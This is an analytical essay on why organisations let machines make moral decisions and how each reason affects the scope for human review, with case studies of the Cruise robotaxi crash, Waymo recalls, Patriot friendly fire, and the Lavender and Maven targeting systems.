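# Why AI systems come to make moral decisions, and how the reason affects the risk

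## Seven reasons for letting a machine decide

Automated moral decision making means letting a computer system make, wholly or partly, a choice that trades off people's interests or claims. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that is now routine, in which kidney exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to decide which patient receives which donor's kidney. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether machines should make such choices. Why the choices reach machines at all is a separate question, and the answer affects how much can go wrong and whether anyone could catch it.

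When a clinic has one appointment left this afternoon and two patients want it, whoever assigns the slot makes a moral decision, because they put one patient's interest ahead of the other's. A booking program that gives the slot to whoever clicks first also makes a moral decision, even if its programmer thought only about queues. So a moral decision doesn't require moral reasoning, and nobody has to have labelled it as moral. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (2023) adopts a similar definition from psychology, by Garrigan and colleagues, which includes any decision about matters such as harm and fairness.

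Suppose the clinic's motive for buying the program was to save a receptionist's wages. Its stated reason, given to patients on its website, is that online booking is fairer. Whether the purchase was justified is a separate question, which depends, for instance, on whether elderly patients now lose out to people with faster phones. The motive is usually the hardest of the three to observe, because organisations publish reasons but have no duty to publish motives. A system bought for a bad motive can still be justified, and the reverse is also possible.

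### Conitzer's list

*Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (Conitzer, 2024) is based on the "why" half of a talk on automated moral decisions that Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, gave at a workshop in Macao in August 2023. It starts by pointing out that ethics lacks a mathematical framework that nearly everyone accepts, while other kinds of reasoning have one. Programs use logic to prove theorems, probability theory underlies the monitoring of the nuclear test ban treaty, and game theory led to poker programs that beat the best humans. The simple candidates for an ethical framework fail in ways that most people find obvious. Under a crude utilitarianism, which counts only total welfare, it would be right to kill a patient with a minor illness and share out the organs among several others.

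Without a framework, a machine would have to learn ethics. Conitzer doubts that any current training environment is rich enough for a system to do this from scratch, so he considers having it learn from people. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues had proposed training systems on human judgments about moral dilemmas, hoping that pooling many people's views would cancel out individual mistakes. But pooling doesn't correct mistakes that most people share, and Conitzer concedes that human moral judgment is an imperfect source to learn from. He still gives seven reasons for letting a machine make these decisions instead of leaving them to people.

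The most familiar reason is speed. Suppose a self-driving car comes upon an accident happening right in front of it. It can brake hard, at some risk to the people inside, or swerve and perhaps hit the car in the next lane. Conitzer claims only that calling in a human at that moment is unlikely to help, because the occupant has no grasp of the situation. He does not address the objection that people should avoid such situations in the first place, for instance by not building self-driving cars.

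Scale is a reason to let a machine decide when there are too many decisions for people to reasonably make each one. For example, a website may have to decide whether to show a particular user a potentially sensitive advertisement. A good decision depends on details about the user, and although one bad decision does little damage, the damage adds up across millions of users.

Complex optimisation covers cases where the moral question is hard to separate from a difficult computation. In a kidney exchange, even finding the largest possible number of transplants is computationally hard, and people may also want to weigh the patients' age or health. Conitzer makes a good case against the compromise of having the program offer a shortlist for a committee to pick from, which is that the shortlist already settles most of the moral question. The number of feasible solutions grows exponentially, so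 the committee cannot look at them all, and a program with no moral criteria cannot guarantee that the shortlist includes even one good solution.

Conitzer uses "better world models" to mean that a machine may predict consequences better than people can. His example is a system that designs drugs and weighs each candidate's expected efficacy against its side effects. A randomised trial would still follow, but starting a trial is a serious decision, and the system may be unable to explain its choice in words. When a system recommends treatment for a single patient, no trial follows to test its choice. This second example is a borderline case under the definition, since only one person's interests may be at stake. Conitzer counts it because the system may have to weigh the patient's pain against the chance of survival, and because other patients could sometimes use the same scarce resources.

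The argument from transparency of process is mainly about bias and corruption. Human decision makers rarely show their workings, and some take bribes. An organisation that commits in advance to one system gets some of the benefits of a fixed policy, because auditors can test the system on many inputs and nobody can bribe it. Somebody might still bribe the people who configure it, which Conitzer does not discuss. He applies the argument to medical resources, to housing and, with much more hesitation, to criminal justice. He also grants that unfair bias in AI systems remains a major problem and that some uses may always need a person in the loop.

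The next reason is that drinking, tiredness, illness or a personal stake in the outcome can impair people's judgment. For example, someone who has been out drinking might try to send a late-night email warning a friend off a man the friend was just talking to. An AI application could hold the message until morning. To do that well, it would have to weigh the sender's likely regret against the friend's welfare, since the warning might be sound.

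The last reason is cost. Conitzer imagines a government health hotline that uses an AI system because it is cheap, even though a trained person would answer calls better. The system then has to decide which callers get through to the few human staff. If the savings did more good elsewhere, say in preventive health education, that would be a justification for using the system, but the motive would still be to save money.

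Only one of the seven reasons, poor human judgment, depends on how the machine's moral judgment compares with a person's, and that person is drunk, tired or biased. The other six would hold even if the machine's moral judgment were mediocre, which is why such systems are used despite the missing framework.

Conitzer says that the reasons overlap and that the list is presumably incomplete. Kidney exchange, for example, appears under both complex optimisation and transparency. Freedman and colleagues, who stated the first three reasons in 2020, used bail as an example of a computation beyond human ability, whereas Conitzer discusses criminal justice under transparency. He declines to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms in any of his examples. He thinks the list should be useful even to someone who opposes all of these uses and wants to know why others go ahead with them.

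### What a reviewer can catch

Conitzer briefly assesses the risk that comes with each reason, because he thinks you can often learn something about a system's dangers from the reason for using it. He sets aside the risks of leaving the same decisions to people.

| Reason | Conitzer's verdict on the risk | Scope for human review |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No inherent limit on how bad the consequences can be | None before the act |
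| Scale | Limited, if review goes well | Periodic checks of a sample, more often for weightier decisions |
| Complex optimisation | Could be limited | A person can compare the machine's solution with a human one each time |
| Better world models | Significantly higher where people cannot follow the reasons | A reviewer may have time and still not understand |
| Transparency of process | Tricky: a power to overrule removes much of the benefit, and giving it up raises the risk | Perhaps only a supermajority of human judges may overrule |
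| Poor human judgment | Higher where review is impossible, limited where it is possible | Sometimes a second person can take a quick look |
| Cost | Limited, if review goes well | Periodic checks, as for scale |

Nearly every row depends on whether a person can review the decision in time and understand it. The exception is transparency, where the reviewer may have plenty of time and understand the case well. The question there is whether to let the reviewer intervene, since a person who can overrule the system can also bring back bias or bribery.

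Human review means that a person examines a machine's decision and can change it, but different forms of review protect people to very different degrees. Review before the act puts the decision on hold until a person has examined it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, considers this potentially the most consequential stage because the person can still step in before the output takes effect (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Review after the act, which includes appeals and audits, can restore a deleted post but cannot undo a kidney transplant.

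In sampled review, people check a selection of decisions to find errors in the system as a whole. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and recommends that the sample include different types of outcome, both favourable and unfavourable. If each decision has a chance *s* of being sampled and a fault has affected *k* decisions, the chance that reviewers see at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. At a 10% rate, that chance is 99.5% for a fault that has affected 50 decisions, but only 41% for one that has affected five. Reviewers still have to recognise the fault, and by then the harm has usually happened, so sampled review suits advertisements much better than medical treatment.

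An override is a human decision that replaces the machine's in one case. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, lists the power to disregard, override or reverse a high-risk system's output separately from the power to stop the whole system. For remote biometric identification, the rule also requires two competent people to each confirm a match before the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) acts on it, except in policing and border control where the law treats this as disproportionate.

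All of this assumes that the reviewer scrutinises the machine's output. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept such output without enough scrutiny. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automatic, and some researchers call this arrangement "quasi-automation". The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does too little about design and context, which also cause the bias.

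Automation bias makes some of Conitzer's milder verdicts look optimistic, although he warns against assuming that people can always step in effectively and mentions overworked physicians who lack the time to study a proposed treatment. The problem is worse for some of the seven reasons than for others. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Better world models and poor human judgment raise the same problem, because the argument for using the machine is also an argument against relying on the reviewer. With complex optimisation, a comparison with a human solution can show that the machine did better than a person, but not that it chose well among the solutions nobody looked at. Calling a solution "better" also assumes some way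 of ranking solutions.

Conitzer gives cost the same verdict as scale, but cost also has a problem of its own. Reviewers have to be paid, so a deployer that brought in the system to cut the wage bill has a standing incentive to cut the review as well.

### The older argument over moral machines

An earlier list than Conitzer's answered the somewhat different question of why to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that does its own moral reasoning, about more than safety, without a person's input at the time. Researchers had argued that such machines were inevitable, that they would keep robots from harming people, and that they would cope with situations no engineer could foresee as robots grew too complex to predict. They had also argued that the machines would earn the public's trust, refuse to take part in immoral acts and reason about morality better than we do, and that even a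 failed attempt to build one would teach us something about ethics.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue against these reasons in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. Their main distinction is between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, lives depend on Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack, but the operator decides. They argue that engineers can prevent harm by making machines safe, such as by putting a sensor in a lift door, without giving them moral reasoning. The claim that machines would reason better than people about morality presupposes a standard of moral truth to judge them by, which is close to the gap that Conitzer starts from. On trust, they observe that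 the public may accept a technology that is not acceptable, much as a stated reason can persuade people without justifying anything. They end by calling for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, examine the reasons one by one and defend a qualified version of most of them. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe, and that inevitability alone is not a reason in favour of anything. But they argue that safety is not a sufficient guide when one person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for all its patients, or when safety conflicts with another value. A care robot built only for safety might insist that a patient take a pill the patient has refused, ignoring the patient's right to choose. Safety also does not require a robot to rescue someone from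 a river, only not to push them in. In such cases they want the machine to make moral judgments, provided that passing the judgment to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise unsuitable. They would decide this separately for each use.

Formosa and Ryan seem to have the stronger argument on safety, since no sensor can measure who should be treated first in triage. Corti is a less clear case than either pair suggests, because both assume that the operator's presence settles the matter. The tool presumably needs a threshold for which calls are worrying, and a more cautious threshold catches more heart attacks but sends more ambulances to people who don't need them. If operators tend to follow the alert, whoever set the threshold has shaped a moral decision, even though the program does no ethical reasoning.

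Conitzer's list can explain a case like that, and the older one mostly cannot. His reasons show how an organisation with no interest in machine ethics ends up with a machine that makes moral decisions, because it wanted to place advertisements or answer the phone more cheaply. Most of the older reasons assume that somebody wants the machine to reason morally. They explain design choices, such as why an engineer would write ethical principles into a system or build it to refuse its owner's orders. The older list also includes the robot that meets a situation its makers never imagined. This differs from complex optimisation, where people know the problem but cannot compute the answer.

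The lists overlap in the condition that Formosa and Ryan attach to their defence. Their "too slow" and "too inefficient" cover the same reasons as Conitzer's speed, scale and cost. Their main example is also his first, a driverless car in an emergency, where a person could not take over the decision in time even if everyone wanted that.

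## Speed: a driverless car in an emergency

When a self-driving car asks its driver to take control, the driver has to look up, work out what is happening and act. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) defines takeover time as the time from the request, or from the event on the road that should prompt the driver, to when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average times it collected from earlier studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but all except one are 8.7 seconds or less. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), puts the average across studies at 2.72 seconds.

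At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres every second. In 2.72 seconds it travels 13.4 × 2.72 ≈ 36 metres before the driver has done anything, and it still needs room to brake. At 65 mph it travels 79 metres in that time. Drivers on real roads can be quicker. The same review cites 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, though many of these drivers were probably test drivers, paid to watch the road. A quick response isn't always a good one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes from earlier research that a driver's mental load and grasp of the situation also affect how well the takeover goes. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so only remote staff on a video link could step in.

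### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two firms' timelines and disputed some of their conclusions.

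At about 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. Times in the table are in seconds from when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −7.7 | The robotaxi's software predicts that she will cross its lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
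| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the car is 6.55 metres short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
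| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch between the wheels' rotation and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) beyond its first stop |

She survived, with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

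No person could have taken over in time to prevent the robotaxi's first impact. At 18.4 mph, its speed when the woman landed, a car covers 22 metres in an average takeover time, more than three times the distance available. It is less clear whether the software could have prevented the impact. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, but she landed at that moment, so the software would have had no time to recognise her. It had a better chance two seconds earlier, when the Nissan struck her in plain view of the robotaxi's cameras. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's own path.

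Exponent concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own braking calculation. It also thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would then need just over a second to brake. Koopman objects that the robotaxi had been accelerating towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, where California law requires drivers to slow down. He seems right that the car had reduced its safety margin before the emergency began.

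### Who chose the pull-over

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated where the impact had occurred and how likely an injury was, and chose a manoeuvre accordingly. A frontal impact with a pedestrian would have led to an emergency stop. But the car's laser sensors barely detected the woman just before the impact, and the software wrongly registered a side impact, which it treated as less severe. The rule for that case was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software did not recognise this. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The rule worked as its designers intended, but the software applied it using wrong information about the impact and the car's lane.

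The choice between stopping in place and pulling over is a moral decision. Stopping in place protects anyone who may be under the car or beside it. Pulling over protects passengers and the traffic behind, and keeps the road open for fire engines. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suspects, without claiming to know, that this pushed its designers towards pulling over. Whatever their motive, people made the decision when they wrote the rule, and on the night the software only had to work out which case it was in.

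Speed is also a poor explanation for automating this part of the response. The car had to brake within a fraction of a second, but once it had stopped, it did not have to move off again a twentieth of a second later. Remote staff were on the line within five seconds of the impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for their confirmation among the choices that could have avoided the dragging entirely. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what the car had hit. So a designer can have a good reason to automate one decision and then also automate the next, even though the reason no longer applies.

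We learn little about choices like these from surveys such as the Moral Machine website, which ask people whom a driverless car should hit, for instance one old pedestrian or two young ones. Such surveys specify who is standing where and what each action will do, whereas the Cruise software had lost track of the woman and detected only "occupied space" in front of the car. Its collision rule treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so nobody's age could have made a difference. The designers' trade-offs were about how fast to approach a crosswalk with someone on it and whether a car may move after a collision before a person has looked at the video, which surveys rarely cover.

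### What limits the harm

The harm one car can do is limited by its weight, its speed and the number of people nearby, although Conitzer sees no inherent limit on the harm when speed rules out review. The larger worry is that every car in a fleet follows the same rule. Suppose the software mishandles a situation that each car meets once in ten years. In a fleet of 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's in November 2026, that situation comes up more than once a day. A human driver with the same weakness would also meet the situation once a decade, but most other drivers wouldn't share the weakness. The total harm from a bad rule therefore depends mainly on how soon somebody finds and changes it.

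Engineers can look for bad rules before the cars go out. Waymo (2023), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, cites reconstructions of fatal crashes and collision-avoidance tests as evidence of safety alongside its road miles. This lets people review the rule instead of each decision, and take as long as they need. But they can only test situations they think of. Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through a crash like the one in San Francisco as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A cautious default helps with situations that engineers don't foresee. If a car must stay still after any contact until a person has checked the cameras, its designers don't need to have imagined another car throwing a woman into its path. However, cars following this rule would block lanes more often.

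Review after a crash depends on what the company does with the information. The investigation that Cruise published found that more than 100 of its employees knew of the dragging by the morning after the crash. In most of that day's meetings with officials, Cruise didn't mention it and relied on a video that a poor connection probably disrupted. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The chief executive kept the fleet running and called the crash an "extremely rare event". California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits 22 days after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles nine days later.

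Waymo moved much faster in April 2026, when one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It restricted the whole fleet's operation in bad weather the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It then recalled 3,791 cars, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. A company that owns every car and can update them remotely doesn't have to wait for thousands of owners to visit a garage. But Waymo was still working on the full remedy in mid-May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), which also mentions a recall of more than 1,200 cars in 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road.

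A company can respond quickly to a fault without fixing it. Later in 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 had driven onto closed freeways (six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, 2026). It kept the fleet off freeways while it worked on a fix. By October the cars were back on freeways. Eight more entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three did so on 9 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California then barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company recalled all 4,488 cars. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, but at the end of November its only remedy was again to keep the cars off freeways.

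Waymo's other recall that month concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and the company had finished updating the cars about two weeks before it filed the notice. The problem with school buses has been harder to fix. Waymo sent out an update in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known violations came after it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal regulators are now examining whether the fix failed in nearly 3,000 cars.

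Physics limits the harm from each driverless car crash, and the company can limit repeat crashes by withdrawing or correcting its fleet. Neither limit comes from the reason for automating, so Conitzer's claim still holds in a narrower form. A taxi company can stop driving on freeways for a few months, but someone racing an opponent may not be able to pause.

### The safety record

The case for tolerating such faults is that fewer people get hurt overall. Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles driven without a human up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in those areas, whoever was at fault. The 95% corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies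 about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers, so one or two more Waymo crashes would noticeably change the percentage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, independently analyzed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and compared them with all human driving in the same four cities and years, some 222 billion miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives a rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Because robotaxi companies must report even trivial contacts,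 the researchers first had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and only 22% of 736 qualified. They could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors, who don't have to publish their driverless mileage.

Both analyses favor Waymo, and the independent one makes it hard to attribute the advantage to the company's own counting. The cause of the advantage is less certain. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics say the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works, because it sets new cars full of sensors against everything people drive, including old cars. They may be right, but automatic braking is also a case of a machine acting because a person would be too slow. For the question of what limits the harm, a better objection is that one can learn little from an average about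 a fault that all the cars share. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's figures come only from city roads that the company had mapped beforehand. An earlier version of Waymo's data page likewise described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, while the repeated closed-lane incidents happened on freeways.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child considerably harder. If that is correct, it is the clearest example from this period of how a faster decision can reduce harm to a pedestrian. Two federal agencies are still investigating.

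## Speed against an opponent: choosing targets in war

Traffic sets the deadline for decisions on the road, but in war either an opponent or one's own commander can set it. A missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second covers its last 30 kilometres in 20 seconds, and the defenders must respond within that time. A staff choosing buildings to bomb next week works at whatever pace its commander wants. Both may use a machine because it is fast, but only the staff could be given more time by its own commander.

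### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and launches missiles at those classified as hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three airmen. Another battery wrongly tracked a second American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the campaign, according to a Fox News summary of an official report. On those figures, two of the eleven objects they shot down were friendly.

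On 22 March, the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, a symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Such missiles home in on radar, so the crew had reason to think they were the target. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew then fired, in line with their rules for self-defence. Caplin (2004), the junior minister who reported the British inquiry's findings to Parliament, listed the failure of the Tornado's IFF among several contributory factors. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the IFF had appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working.

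The computer had followed its criteria correctly. According to the ministry's text, copied in the pilots' forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were "very broad". The Tornado met them as it began its descent to the Ali Al Salem air base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Whoever wrote them made a moral decision, as Cruise's designers did with their rule for pulling over. Broad criteria protect the radar crew against more kinds of missile but endanger pilots whose flight path resembles a missile's.

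The crew could have refused to fire. A lecture on the system at MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describes one officer who identifies the object and decides whether to engage, and an assistant who launches the missile, with an override available. The crew may also have had more time than a reader would expect. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction.

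The crew had little to check the classification against, though. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" and connects this with its communications equipment. The phrase seems to mean that the battery was working without outside help, since the ministry says the crew launched the missile themselves. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found in its report on the Patriot's performance that this isolation was a general problem. Radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the batteries to hold fire, but MIT Technology Review quotes the board's finding that a battery could be "very much alone". Training had also left the operators poorly prepared. An Army briefing, covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that they had practised mainly against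 ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied.

People did review the decision before acting on it, but the review failed. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the computer's mistake, and the mistake had also created the hurry, because an aircraft coming in to land would not have called for immediate self-defence. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. That would help most with aircraft, where there may be minutes to spare, and only if operators also get information from outside the battery. With a ballistic missile 20 seconds away, the main protection for friendly pilots is the work people do beforehand on the criteria and on IFF. The board said IFF had performed "very poorly". According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board also called the underlying problem "not exactly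 a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it properly.

### Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation into a system that the Israeli army allegedly used to choose people to kill in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such tools. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims.

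According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Longreads (2024) quotes the investigation's claim that, early in the war, officers had general approval to adopt the lists without having to examine the intelligence behind them. One source said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

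The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists. The figures for the error rate, the length of the list and the 20 seconds all still depend on the unnamed officers' accounts.

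If the officers' account is right, the army chose to work this fast. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour per name, 50 officers would need about three months of eight-hour days. An army at war may be unwilling to spend that long, but the officers said that most people on the list were of low importance, and few such people can have posed a threat too urgent to allow an hour's review. The army could also have shortened the list by raising the score at which a person became a target.

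The reported check could not have caught many mistakes either. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. Confirming that each target was male would have removed the women among them, but none of the men the system had mistaken for militants. An officer who spent ten minutes on that one question would have done no better.

### Maven and the war in Iran

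The American counterpart is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how it grew into a system that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence, and gives commanders options for striking a target. The data company Palantir became its main contractor. Soha's *Quân đội Mỹ sử dụng Claude AI trong chiến dịch Iran*, a Vietnamese summary of Washington Post reporting, states that Maven added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024, and puts the number of military users at more than 20,000.

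The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The language model's contribution is less certain. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report in which unnamed people familiar with the programme said that Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. One of them said that work that used to take weeks now happened almost in real time. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that in June a senior Pentagon official claimed the strikes had also used Grok, the model built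 by Elon Musk's xAI.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because planners had prepared many of the targets before the war and staff can work side by side. Forty teams with 25 targets each would have had nearly an hour per target. The later pace, which Newsmax gives as 300 to 500 targets a day, left less time to prepare new ones in advance. Without knowing how many people checked each target and what they looked at, outsiders can't tell whether the American review was any better than the one the Israeli officers described.

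An attack on the town of Minab hit an elementary school next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and killed an estimated 120 children. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian report that is not a strong source, puts the total death toll above 165. It says that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry attributed the strike to an American cruise missile, and that people familiar with the findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images reportedly show that the school had been separate from the base since about 2017, which a better check might have caught.

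Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports the view of an outsider, a Ukrainian drone developer, that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The reported findings concern old data, which people could have used without any AI. The findings don't show whether Maven or Claude proposed the target. But the building had been there for years, and someone with a recent picture and a few minutes could probably have seen that it was a school.

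### The developers' limits

Companies have tried to restrict what the military does with their models. Google was Maven's first AI contractor, and in 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons, though it has since dropped that ban.

Anthropic stayed in the programme but wanted two limits, on mass surveillance inside the United States and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused them. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. The military kept using Claude in the meantime. One of the Washington Post's sources said that if Anthropic cut off access, the government might use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. Money.bg reports that Anthropic filed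 two federal lawsuits.

The administration then turned its position into policy with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. An introduction to the analysis by Nguyen and Horowitz at the Council on Foreign Relations says many people see the order to end such contracts as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

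The government has a reasonable argument, since few people would want a software supplier to be able to switch off a missile defence during an attack. But the same clause prevents a supplier from enforcing its own limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limit also wouldn't have forced anyone to review targets more slowly, because a system formally isn't fully autonomous if officers approve each strike, even if they take only seconds.

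### The case for speed

The military argues that the faster side wins. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says that cutting the time from detecting a target to destroying it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report on the text. According to the doctrine, fast warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It forecasts a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a person monitors. According to the presidential memorandum, AI can also protect American troops and make strikes more precise, which would spare civilians.

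The best argument for speed is that it limits the enemy's ability to hit back. An air force that destroys a missile launcher early saves the people it would have killed later. According to Soha's summary of The Washington Post's reporting, faster planning reduced Iran's capacity to counterattack. Launchers also move, so the air force may lose the target during a slow review. The argument applies much less to headquarters and warehouses, and hardly at all to a low-ranking militant at home. An army could therefore set a different pace for each kind of target, moving fast only where speed is useful.

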